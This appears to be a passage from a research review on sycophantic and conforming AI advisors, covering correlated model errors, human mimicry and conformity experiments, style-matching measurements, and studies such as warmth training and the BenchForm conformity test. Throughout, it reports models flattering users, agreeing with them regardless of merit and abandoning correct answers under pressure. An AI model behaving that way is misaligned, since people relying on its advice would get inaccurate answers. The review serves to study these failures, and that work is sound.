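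Warning people that a chatbot may be sycophantic only partly protects them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100-round conversations and counted how often an ideal reasoner became 99% sure of a falsehood. This happened more often with a chatbot that chose its replies to please in only 10% of rounds than with an impartial one, even when the chatbot could report only true facts. Reasoners who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, and estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies, were misled far less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot. A moderately sycophantic chatbot misled these reasoners more than an extremely sycophantic one, which they soon learned to discount.

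In the yes-or-no example, an agent that knew the exact value of *a* could apply the right multiplier and avoid overconfidence, though it couldn't recover the advisor's lost opinion. The reasoners in Chandra and colleagues' model have to infer the equivalent of *a* from the same replies they use to learn about the world. Both models describe an ideal reasoner consulting a single source, but a real agent could often run a test instead of asking again.

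### When both make the same mistakes

The worked example assumed independent errors, and two language models rarely have them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models are both wrong. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

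For error rates of 30% and 20%, the probability that the agent and advisor are both wrong is 0.06 + 0.183ρ. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge the same claims separately, and used simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, the correlation averaged 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. At 0.36, the agent and advisor are both wrong 12.6% of the time, and agreement is right 83% of the time instead of 90%, even though the advisor never gives way. The accuracy of the advisor's report is still 0.80 − 0.10a, so testing the advisor alone would not reveal the problem.

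At the extreme, the advisor is a copy of the asking agent that reads the same material and gives the same answer every time. When it agrees, the answer is right 70% of the time, the same as if the advisor always gave way. Real copies vary somewhat from one run to the next, but asking the same model again is still a poor substitute for an independent opinion. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered each of a set of graduate-level science questions 50 times. In 77% of the results, at least four fifths of the answers agreed, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. A few of the questions seem to have faulty answer keys, but probably not enough to explain such a high error rate.

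Choosing an advisor from another family helps only a little. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 raises the reliability of agreement from 83% to 85%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using an advisor that is right 90% of the time raises the reliability to 90%. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairs from different families accepted the same false claim almost as often as pairs from one family (8.9% against 9.8%), and that accuracy mattered more.

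Family seems to matter more when a model reviews a model-written answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models wrong answers to medical questions about images, in a fresh context and without naming the source. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a similar bias toward wrong solutions from the reviewer's own family, and strong reasoning models gained most from reviewers outside their own family. A reviewer presumably rates a mistake as plausible if it would have made the same one.

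Models from different companies can also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so improving accuracy may not solve the problem.

The same limit applies to adding more advisors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which a standard formula from survey statistics, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), converts to about 2.2 independent votes. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if errors were independent. A verdict counted as right if it matched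 the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

An agent therefore can't tell from the rate of agreement alone whether its advisor is giving way. In the worked example, agreement 75% of the time could mean that the advisor's errors are independent of the agent's and it gives way in about a third of disagreements. It could equally mean that the advisor never gives way and its errors have a correlation of 0.36 with the agent's. Collecting the advisor's answers without showing it the agent's view would distinguish the two cases, because the advisor can't give way to a view it hasn't seen. But hiding the agent's view would only stop the advisor from giving way, and an advisor with the same blind spots as the agent would still agree with it.

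## Human experiments on mimicry and on advisers who know the client's view

Psychologists have long compared the judgements people make with and without seeing someone else's answer. Seeing the other answer usually shifts their judgement, for trained experts as well as students. The experiments on copied style are more famous but less reliable. Most of them measure how a person reacts to being copied by a partner, so that person corresponds to the agent asking for advice.

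### Copied gestures and words

In 1999 the psychologists Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh had 35 students take turns describing photographs with each of two partners, both research assistants posing as students. One partner kept rubbing their face and the other kept shaking a foot, and only one of them smiled. The students smiled about once a minute with the smiling partner and about once every three minutes with the other. They also tended to copy each partner's mannerism. None mentioned the mannerisms when the experimenters asked afterwards what had stood out.

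A second experiment reversed the roles. An assistant copied the posture and gestures of 37 students and sat in a relaxed, neutral position with 35 others. On a nine-point scale, the first group rated the assistant's likability at 6.62 and the second at 5.91. The first group also thought the conversation had gone more smoothly.

Neither result has a strong replication record. FORRT's *The chameleon effect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication and calls it mixed, because people copied smiles but not foot shaking or face rubbing. Smiling is the least surprising of these to replicate, since people have many reasons to smile back. Förster, Georg and Röseler, in *Replication of the Chameleon Effect*, call their replication of the first experiment a "partial success". Majka, White and colleagues, in *The affiliative consequences of same-race and cross-race mimicry*,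 observe that few studies have replicated and extended the effect of mimicry on liking.

*Cognitive mechanisms of being imitated* (Wicher, Farmer and Hamilton, 2023) points out that the assistant in mimicry experiments always knows whether she is supposed to copy the participant, so she may also smile more or sound warmer when she does. The comparison group is a problem too. In some studies the assistant sits still, which can feel unnatural, and in others she does the opposite of what the participant does. In one cosmetics shop, customers spent more with a salesperson who didn't copy them than with one who moved in opposition. Experiments that use opposition as the baseline may therefore measure annoyance as much as liking.

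A computer delivers the same words in the same voice every time, which can avoid some of these problems. Bailenson and Yee (2005) had 69 students listen to a virtual character argue that students should always carry their identity cards. The character copied some listeners' head movements four seconds later, and for the rest it replayed another participant's movements. Listeners found the copying character more persuasive and rated it more favourably, and very few noticed the copying.

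Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, used a similar method. In their first study, 50 people felt more rapport with virtual characters that copied their head and body movements. In a second study of 40 more people, with predictions and analysis fixed in advance, copying had no effect on rapport or on trust, including trust measured by behaviour in a maze. In a review of the wider literature, Hale and Hamilton (2016) call effects of mimicry such as liking "fragile".

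The evidence on copying people's words has held up somewhat better, and this kind of mimicry is closer to what an AI advisor does. In *Mimicry for money* (van Baaren, 2003), a waitress repeated half of her customers' orders word for word, and customers tipped more when she did. In a second experiment, these tips also exceeded what customers had left before the study began. ABC News' *Are You a Good Tipper?* reported that tips almost doubled. Van Baaren later tested whether repetition worked by reassuring customers that the waitress had heard them. Exact repetition still earned more than paraphrasing the order or visibly writing it down.

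The goodwill extends to people other than the one who does the copying. In two field experiments with 460 people, described in *The spillover effect of mimicry*, Muniak, Genschow and colleagues found that people were more helpful to a third person after someone had copied their words. A generous tip is therefore poor evidence that the customer judged the waitress trustworthy, since he or she may just be in a better mood.

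### Trust between negotiators

The strongest evidence that mimicry affects trust comes from *Chameleons bake bigger pies and take bigger pieces* (Maddux, Mullen and Galinsky, 2007), in which 52 pairs of business students negotiated a job offer over eight issues, some of which mattered more to one side than to the other. In 34 pairs, one person was told to copy the other's mannerisms subtly. These pairs earned an average of 12,512 points between them, against 11,739 for the rest, out of a possible 13,200. Most of the gain went to the person copying, but the partner lost nothing.

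In a second experiment, pairs negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer could pay at most $500,000 and the seller needed at least $553,000, so no price would satisfy both. But the seller also needed a job after a long sailing trip, and the buyer needed managers. If the seller revealed the need for a job, the two could make a deal that included one. Ten of 15 pairs reached such a deal when the buyer copied the seller, compared with two of 16 when the buyer did not.

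Sellers reported more trust in buyers who had copied them more, though not more liking or rapport. The trust result is shaky because there were only 31 pairs, the buyers estimated how much they had copied, and the sellers rated their trust after they knew whether the negotiation had succeeded. A good deal could have produced the trust. Maddux and colleagues found no effect of copying in another study, in which 112 students bargained over a single issue and had no trade-offs to discover. So copying may help mainly by getting people to disclose what they want. An executor whose software sends the advisor its full transcript has already disclosed everything, so it would gain nothing from this effect.

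### Rank and copying

*Echoes of Power*, by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2012), examined who copies whom outside the laboratory. The team analysed discussions among Wikipedia editors and oral arguments before the US Supreme Court, and looked only at function words such as articles, prepositions and quantifiers. People choose these words with little thought, and the choice depends less on the topic than the choice of nouns does. For each class of word, the measure of how far speaker b copies speaker a is

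P(b's reply uses the class | a's remark used it) − P(b's reply uses the class)

Suppose a lawyer uses a quantifier in 30% of all replies to a justice, but in 36% of the replies that follow a quantifier from that justice. The lawyer's score is the difference, 0.06. Subtracting the overall rate keeps two people who both use many quantifiers from seeming to copy each other.

Wikipedia editors copied administrators more than they copied other editors, and lawyers copied justices more than justices copied lawyers. This fits the theory's prediction about rank, at least for style. But the result is observational, and justices and lawyers differ in more than rank, since justices mostly ask questions and lawyers mostly answer them. Wikipedia's administrators also copied others more than ordinary editors did, which a simple account based on rank would not predict. Perhaps editors who adapt to others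 are more likely to be promoted.

Lawyers copied the sentence style of justices who went on to vote against them more than that of other justices. These were presumably the justices they most needed to persuade, which suggests that dependence on the listener matters as well as formal rank. The result also clearly shows that style can converge without views converging, since the lawyers built their sentences a little more like those justices' own while arguing against what the justices thought.

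### Hearing the answer first

Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s are the classic studies of how people conform to others' stated views. A student sat among several others and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People doing the task alone made errors less than 1% of the time. The 123 students in Asch's 1956 report gave the majority's wrong answer on about 37% of the 12 rounds, although roughly a quarter of them never did. Most of the effect disappeared when one other person in the group answered correctly.

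Asch's conformity effect replicates well, unlike the chameleon effect. Franzen and Mader (2023) ran the experiment with 210 people in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%. Paying people for correct answers weakened the effect but didn't remove it, lowering the error rate to 25%.

Deutsch and Gerard (1955) distinguished two reasons for giving way. Under *informational influence*, people accept someone else's answer as evidence about the world. Under *normative influence*, they go along to meet other people's expectations. To separate the two, the researchers had some participants answer anonymously by pressing a button in a partitioned booth. Errors fell but did not disappear, so some participants probably doubted what they saw. Other participants heard that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. Although the prize rewarded accuracy, these participants made about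 twice as many errors as the anonymous individuals, apparently because competing for it made them feel responsible to the group.

Informational influence is often reasonable, since several people who independently pick the same line are usually right. Deutsch and Gerard also found that people who wrote down their own answer before hearing the others made far fewer errors. An advisor could do the same by committing to an answer before it reads the asking agent's view.

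### Second opinions

Unlike students judging lines, fingerprint examiners are trained in their task and have a professional reputation at stake. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. None recognised the prints. A colleague told each examiner that the pair was the one the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, then asked them to ignore this and judge only the prints. Three said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one repeated the original verdict.

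Only five examiners took part, and examiners sometimes change their minds without prompting. When Ulery and colleagues (2012) retested examiners after about seven months, the examiners failed to repeat roughly one in ten of their match and no-match decisions. Four changes out of five is a far higher rate, but the experiment can't give a reliable estimate of how often such information sways an examiner in ordinary work.

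Elmore and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence from a larger trial. About 150 pathologists diagnosed skin biopsies, then diagnosed the same biopsies again at least a year later. The second time, some also saw a diagnosis attributed to an earlier pathologist, which was always either more or less severe than their own first diagnosis. In both cases, they shifted toward it more often than the control group shifted in the same direction. General caution would have produced only the shift toward more severe diagnoses.

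Hiding the first verdict from a second reader has a drawback as well as a benefit. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in breast screening, and Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) compared Dutch screening in which the second reader could see the first reader's verdict with screening in which they could not. Blinded reading detected a larger share of the cancers but also sent more women for further tests. The gain comes partly from having two opinions that can differ, and somebody then has to resolve the differences. In agent pipelines, this is usually left to the asking agent, which already favours one side.

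In all these studies the second judge knew a colleague's verdict. Murrie and colleagues (2013) studied a situation closer to that of an adviser who knows what the client wants. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on standard risk scales, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The gap was larger on the scale that left more to the expert's judgement, which suggests that an AI advisor's independence is also most at risk on questions that call for judgement.

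### Saying and then believing

Advisers who adjust what they say to suit a client may also change their own opinion. Higgins and Rholes (1978) had students read an ambiguous description of a man and then describe him in writing to a listener who they believed either liked or disliked him. The students slanted their descriptions to match the listener's attitude, and their own later impressions and memories of the man shifted in the same direction. Students who knew the listener's attitude but never wrote a description showed no such shift, so the writing itself seems to matter.

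Later work by Echterhoff, Higgins and colleagues found that people who slanted a message to earn money, or to please a listener from a group they didn't identify with, mostly did not come to believe it, though their messages were just as slanted as those of people who did. Speakers came to believe their messages when they trusted the listener's view of the matter, so the effect is also a form of informational influence.

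A language model could show something similar for a different reason. Its earlier reply stays in the context, so if it slanted a diagnosis toward the asking agent, that diagnosis is part of the input for its next reply. In people the shift persisted in memory for weeks, but a model that starts with a fresh context, without the earlier reply, has nothing to carry over.

### Opinions copied by a partner

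The mimicry experiments used gestures or repeated words, whereas an advisor that gives way copies an opinion. *Heart rate synchrony in minimal social interactions in relation to mimicry* (Wicher, Murata and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates copying opinions from copying movements. Participants pointed to which of two paintings they preferred. In one group, an assistant then chose the same painting or the other one through a recorded voice, so there was no gesture to match. In the other group, the assistant was looking at different paintings and copied only the hand movement. *Neural mechanisms of BeMim* (Wicher and Hamilton, 2024) reports that copied choices led to liking.

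If this result holds, people are pleased when someone agrees with them, even if that person doesn't imitate their manner. Agreement about the cause of a software crash might please them as much as a shared taste in paintings, but unlike shared taste, it could be wrong.

### AI systems that adapt to people

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied an AI system's agreement and tone independently. In their experiment, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot running GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The chatbot first described benefits and concerns and asked for the person's opinion. It then either argued only for the person's side or continued to present both sides. Its instructions also called for either warmth and praise or a neutral, professional tone.

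Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale, and the team counted how many of those who started with a leaning kept or strengthened it.

| Chatbot | Authenticity | Kept or strengthened their view |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, adapts | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| Neutral, both sides | 3.71 | 57.1% |
| Complimentary, adapts | 3.55 | 67.9% |
| Complimentary, both sides | 4.03 | 60.4% |

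Agreement made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and the complimentary one less so. Higher perceived authenticity predicted greater trust. Praise apparently made people suspicious of the agreement that came with it. One 26-year-old man who talked to the neutral, adapting version thought it agreed with him because he was making good points, but it had been instructed to agree with whatever he said.

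The differences in authenticity were modest, at less than half a point. Participants also perceived little difference in tone, rating the complimentary versions 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. Attitudes to self-driving cars did not change overall. More people kept or strengthened their view with the adapting versions, but the average strengthening was no larger than with the versions that gave both sides. Because the topic has no right answer, the experiment can't show whether anyone trusted the chatbot more than its accuracy warranted.

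A small study at Leiden University did roughly the reverse by having an AI system copy people's style while opposing their opinions. In *Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (Buckley McMahon, 2026), 20 people each held six short debates with GPT-4o-mini on subjects such as the legal driving age. The model always argued against the participant, reusing their words and sentence structure in half of the debates and avoiding them in the other half.

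People moved an average of 5.7 points out of 100 toward the agent's position when it matched their style and 7.2 points when it did not. They rated their trust in the matching agent at 3.08 out of 5, against 2.79 for the other. The sample was too small to distinguish either difference from chance. Participants also found the matching agent's arguments easier to understand (4.00 against 3.16) and its conversations less demanding. These two differences were statistically significant, but they were the only significant results among about ten questions, so they need to be replicated.

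The non-matching agent also had an advantage unrelated to style. Its instructions let it take the role of an analyst or a policy adviser to keep its wording distinct, and it tended to use formal language and appeal to evidence. Buckley McMahon suggests that this may have made it seem more expert. The matching agent, meanwhile, had to argue in its opponent's vocabulary. An AI advisor that tries too hard to sound like the asking agent could likewise lose some of the words it needs to state a different diagnosis.

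### What carries over to models

In human experiments, copied words and shared preferences probably make people friendlier, while copied gestures do so unreliably if at all. Evidence on trust is thinner, and the better studies disagree. The mimicry experiments hardly measured accuracy, the outcome that matters for advice. The studies that did measure it tested the effect of learning another person's verdict, and found that this can turn right answers into wrong ones. Nothing in this literature shows that sharing someone's phrasing makes an adviser less accurate.

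These findings suggest hypotheses about models but don't settle what models do. Much of the conformity in Asch's experiments came from embarrassment in front of other people, and no one has shown that a model has anything equivalent. Training could still have made a model more compliant than Asch's students, or less compliant if developers rewarded accuracy. The effect may also change between versions, so even a good experiment on one model is weak evidence about its successor. The liking and trust in these studies were felt by people, and an agent asking for advice may be unaffected by an advisor that sounds like it.

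Models are easier to test than people. Elmore's team had to wait a year so that the pathologists would forget their own first diagnoses, and could then show each of them only one version of the prior opinion. With a model, an experimenter can ask the same question hundreds of times in fresh contexts, changing only the opinion in the request and the name attached to it.

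## Measurements of how far language models copy their partner's style

Most research on how language models adapt to a partner measures style, because software can count words and parse grammar in thousands of conversations without anyone judging whether the advice was good. These studies show fairly clearly that models copy their partner's style. The measured amount of copying depends on the model, the features counted and, more than one might expect, the formula used to calculate it.

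### Two measures

Suppose an agent and its advisor each send four short messages. The agent writes, "The cache is not refreshing," and the advisor replies, "Stale records are not the cause." The agent asks, "Should I clear it?" and the advisor answers, "Check the import script first." The agent reports, "The script shows no errors," and the advisor replies, "It reports no errors when it drops a price." The agent asks, "Where does that happen?" and the advisor answers, "At the line that splits product names."

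*Style matching*, which psychologists developed for conversations between people, compares some quantity in two adjacent messages, such as their length or the share of their words that are articles:

1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a and b are the two values. The agent's first message has five words and the reply has six, so their score for length is 1 − 1/11, or 0.91. The third pair has five and nine words and scores 0.71. A score of 1 means the values are equal, and 0 means one message has none of the feature. Swapping a and b doesn't change the score, so it can't show who adapted to whom. The score can also be high by chance, since two unrelated short messages match well on length.

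*One-sided convergence*, the measure that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil's team applied to lawyers and justices, is the probability that a reply has a feature when the previous message had it, minus the probability that any reply has it. Suppose an agent sends an advisor four messages and gets four replies, and the feature is negation (words such as "no" and "not"). Two of the agent's messages contain a negation, and so do both replies to them, so the first probability is 1. Two of the four replies contain one overall, so the second is 0.5 and the advisor scores 0.5. The agent's score toward the advisor uses the three agent messages that follow a reply. Neither of the two that follow a negation contains one, but the other does, so the agent scores 0 − 1/3, or −0.33. Four messages are far too few for a meaningful score, so real studies average over thousands.

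### Models that take over one side of a conversation

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had models continue conversations between people, taken from everyday dialogues in English-learning material, film scripts and radio interviews. From the sixth turn onward, the model took over one speaker's part. The researchers compared its lines with what the person had actually said at that point and with a random line from another conversation.

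The study covered eight sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each came in a *pretrained* version, which had only learned to continue text, and an *instruction-tuned* version, which had further training to answer requests. The 16 models and three collections give 48 combinations, and the table shows the number in which the model's lines were significantly closer to the previous turn.

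| Feature | Closer than a random line | Closer than the person's own reply |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 81% | 63% |
| Function words, such as articles and pronouns | 92% | 10 to 56%, depending on the class |
| Names repeated from the previous turn | 100% | 35% |
| Few words new to the exchange | 85% | 79% |

The models often copied their partners more than people did. Instruction-tuned models generally copied less than pretrained ones, though they repeated names more. Blevins and colleagues suggest that further training encourages a model to add something new to a conversation.

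Some of the apparent copying comes from the formula, which counts two speakers as matching when neither uses a given type of word. In one dialogue a customer says, "I will take ten." The human florist offers to add "some baby's breath", while the largest pretrained Llama asks whether to deliver the order. The model counts as the closer match on quantifiers because neither it nor the customer used one. But the model used quantifiers less than people did regardless of what the customer had said, so this match doesn't show accommodation.

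The team also compared each model's first line with all five earlier turns. On most features, the line was more like those of the speaker the model was continuing than those of the other speaker, just as people's lines are more like their own earlier ones. A model that only copied the nearest text wouldn't show this pattern. An advisor with an established style may therefore keep some of it, although these models were continuing someone else's part and an advisor usually isn't.

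*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) reanalysed the grammar of the everyday dialogues and at first found the opposite ranking. The study measured what share of the grammatical rules in one turn, such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", recurred in the next. The largest instruction-tuned Llama reused 20.8% of them and its pretrained version 15.9%. Every instruction-tuned model reused more rules than the people it replaced.

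But the instruction-tuned models' replies also overlapped more with turns from unrelated conversations, because they contained more grammatical structure that could match. When Eberstadt held the amount of structure constant, the odds that an instruction-tuned model would reuse a given rule were about 0.6 times those of a pretrained one. With that control, the three larger instruction-tuned Gemma models were indistinguishable from people. A developer who compared two advisors by raw overlap could easily mistake the one that writes fuller sentences for the one that copies more.

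### A model talking to itself

*LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (Kandra, Demberg and Koller, 2025) is the closest of these studies to an agent consulting an advisor. The researchers had GPT-4o converse with itself about what makes a good day. Two copies would normally write alike and have little to adapt to, so the researchers gave them 17 different language personas and paired each persona with every other. Twelve of the 136 conversations got stuck in repetition, leaving 124.

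For each grammatical rule that a speaker used in the second half of a conversation, the team checked whether the other speaker had used it in the first half. They ran the same check on the first half of an unrelated conversation. For a rule of average frequency, the odds of finding it were about 22% higher in the same conversation than in the unrelated one for the models, and about 26% higher for people in recorded telephone calls. The models therefore copied their partner's grammar about as much as people did, at least on this one topic.

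In a follow-up, Kandra and colleagues ran one pair of personas through 506 conversations and found that their grammar grew steadily more alike. This result is harder to interpret because both copies may have gradually dropped their personas and returned to GPT-4o's usual style, which would make their grammar more alike without either adapting to the other. The comparison with unrelated conversations largely avoids this problem, since copies in unrelated conversations would also return to that style.

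### Chatbots and their users

People rarely ask a chatbot to take over one side of someone else's conversation, so *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) sampled real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection, up to 5,000 in each of eight languages. It measured one-sided convergence, which allowed it to score the model and the user separately. These are the results for English, with two collections of conversations between people for comparison.

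| Speaker | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, toward its user | .068 | .442 |
| User, toward ChatGPT | .035 | .141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | .036 | .132 |
| People asking for technical help | .022 | .104 |
| People giving technical help | .020 | .103 |

At a score of .442, a noun that ChatGPT used in 10% of its replies overall would appear in about 54% of its replies to messages containing that noun. Users converged toward ChatGPT much as people converge toward each other. In the other seven languages, ChatGPT also converged more than its users did, roughly two to three times as much on function words and three to four times as much on nouns.

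Much of the noun score probably reflects the topic. A reply to a question about a cache can hardly avoid the word "cache", and subtracting the noun's overall frequency doesn't correct for this. Blevins tried to limit the problem by choosing common nouns that had synonyms, where a dictionary of synonyms was available, so that the speaker could have used another word. Reply length also affects the scores. A reply of several hundred words will contain an article whatever the user wrote, which may be why ChatGPT scored only .041 on articles but .213 on negation.

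*Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) examined 1,319 longer English conversations with GPT-4o from the same source. It measured how much more similar each message's mix of function words was to the partner's previous message than to a random message from another conversation. On average, this gap was 1.8 times as large for the model as for the user. The model's gap was 0.171 in its first reply and then stayed near 0.068. Users started lower and slowly moved toward the model in their use of "I" and "you". Many advisors answer an agent only once, so the first-reply figure may be the most relevant one for them.

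The ChatGPT models in these two studies, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are now mainly of historical interest. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a stricter method. They wrote 287 requests in Standard American English, then rewrote them in informal English, British spelling and several dialects without changing the content. They ignored any part of a reply that repeated four or more consecutive words of the request, so that quoting the user didn't count as copying their style. They measured copying with a ratio that is 1 if the replies to two versions differ as much as the versions do, and 0 if the replies don't differ.

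The five chatbots scored at most 0.053 for informal English and at most 0.009 for the grammar of African American English. Their scores ranged from 0.089 to 0.207 for British spelling and from 0.116 to 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin. Tests on open models showed how training produces this uniformity. OLMo-2-7B, for example, scored 0.413 for informal English before instruction tuning and 0.009 after training on preferred replies. However, the trained model's replies still became more formal when the request did.

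These results don't contradict the WildChat ones, because Kou and colleagues left out the kind of repetition that a noun count measures. Current chatbots probably still adopt a user's terms but mostly ignore how casually the user writes. Copying the terms is the greater worry for an advisor because, unlike a casual tone, a label such as "cache error" implies a diagnosis.

The study also bears on whether models copy everyone equally, as simple repetition predicts, or have learned whom to copy, as communication accommodation theory predicts. Kou and colleagues examined both the models' replies and what training on preferred replies rewarded. After they adjusted for how likely each reply had been beforehand, this training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten families of open models. That fits the theory's claim that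 people converge toward prestigious speech. But spelling is also a different kind of feature from dialect grammar, and the team accepts that prestige may not be the cause.

### Whether a change of style changes the answer

Copying a partner's style matters mainly if the model also adopts the partner's views. Two experiments provide evidence on this, and their results seem at first to conflict.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the chatbot replies in 3,667 exchanges with people to be warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten exchanges and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised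 the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and the increase was largest on the medical questions, at 8.6 points.

The gap grew to 11 points when the user added a false belief to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." In a separate estimate, the gap was 6.8 points for plain questions and 11.9 when the user sounded sad. So only about four of the 11 points came from the false belief, and the rest appeared even when the user stated no belief.

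Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to rule out other explanations. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on general knowledge. Their answers were shorter, but a 7-point gap in error rates remained after controlling for length. Training two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style produced error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect, but still raised error rates by up to 14 points when the user stated a false belief. This result is the most relevant to developers, who are more likely to write "be supportive" in an advisor's system prompt than to retrain the advisor.

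The economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) got a more encouraging result from people who took an agreeable chatbot's advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, they gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or deciding how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, some with one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some with no chatbot. Everyone then made a final choice.

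The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 surveyed researchers, 82% had expected the gap to widen. The chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer.

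Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic advisor with no advisor, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared a warm model with its less warm original. A model that makes seven more errors in every hundred answers can still be much better than no advisor. In both experiments, the more agreeable version did worse than the less agreeable one. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, raising the 29 points to 59, it still narrowed the gap between participants, but by less.

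The chatbot's agreeable manner did not seem to be what helped people either. The gap narrowed most when the chatbot stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments, and the team found no sign that flattery made criticism easier to accept. They attribute this to people expecting some flattery and discounting it. Consistent with this, people who seldom used AI benefited less. An asking agent that starts each task with a fresh context has no record of how its advisor usually behaves, so it may be more like those inexperienced users unless training has taught it to expect flattery.

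Neither experiment varied how closely the model matched its partner's wording. A warm model is warm to everyone, including an agent that writes in clipped fragments, and on a strict measure of style matching it may match that agent less than a cold model would. The extra sycophancy in the economists' study came partly from which arguments the chatbot raised, which is a matter of content rather than style. Both experiments therefore support caution about training or instructing an advisor to be agreeable, but they don't show that an advisor that adopts an agent's vocabulary is more likely to adopt its mistakes.

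### What text measures miss

Suppose an agent writes, "The cache is causing the crash." One advisor answers, "The cache is not causing the crash." This reply repeats all of the agent's words and adds one, so it scores 0.92 for matching on length. Another advisor answers, "Agreed. Stale records explain it, so flush them nightly." This reply shares no words with the agent's message, and it scores zero for matching on articles because it has none and the agent used two. By these measures the first advisor copies the agent more closely, although it rejected the agent's diagnosis and the second accepted it.

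Measures of meaning don't solve this. Eberstadt also compared each reply with the previous turn using sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent roughly what a sentence is about. All 16 models stayed closer to the previous turn than people did. But a claim and its denial can score as very similar because they are about the same thing. Eberstadt doesn't count this similarity as accommodation, since a reply may just be staying on topic.

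The two advisors recommend that the agent change different files. We could tell whether seeing the agent's view changed the second advisor's answer from right to wrong only by comparing it with the answer that advisor gives without seeing that view.

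## Experiments that separate an answer from its speaker

When another agent tells an advisor that "the cache is causing this error," the advisor sees both an answer and a sign that the agent believes it. If the advisor then abandons a correct diagnosis, either could be the cause. Communication accommodation theory can explain only the agent's influence, because it requires someone to accommodate to. In recent experiments that presented the answer without a speaker, small models still abandoned most of their correct answers.

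### The usual conformity test

Most studies of conformity in language models adapt Asch's experiments by describing invented participants in the prompt. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced a well-known early example, BenchForm, which contains 3,299 reasoning questions. A model answers each question alone, then answers it again after six other agents have all agreed on an answer. In some versions the six are simply right or wrong, while in others they build a record first. Under the "trust" protocol they answer several earlier questions correctly and then get the last one wrong, and under the "doubt" protocol they do the reverse.

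BenchForm's conformity rate is the share of questions answered correctly alone that the model gets wrong when other agents are present, so it is a harmful revision rate. Its independence rate is the share of those questions that the model still gets right under both the trust and the doubt protocols. Among the largest models of five series, the conformity rate averaged 23.5% when the six agents were simply wrong, 31.3% under trust and 47.2% under doubt. Individual models varied widely when faced with six wrong agents, with Qwen2-7B abandoning 95.3% of its correct answers and Llama 3.1 70B abandoning 9.2%.

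"Conformity" is an odd name for the 47.2% result, because the six agents give the right answer in the last round of the doubt protocol, and a model that answers wrongly has moved away from them. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. A more lasting problem is that when six agents name the same wrong answer, BenchForm can't separate the effect of having six speakers from the effect of repeating the claim six times.

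### Taking the speaker away

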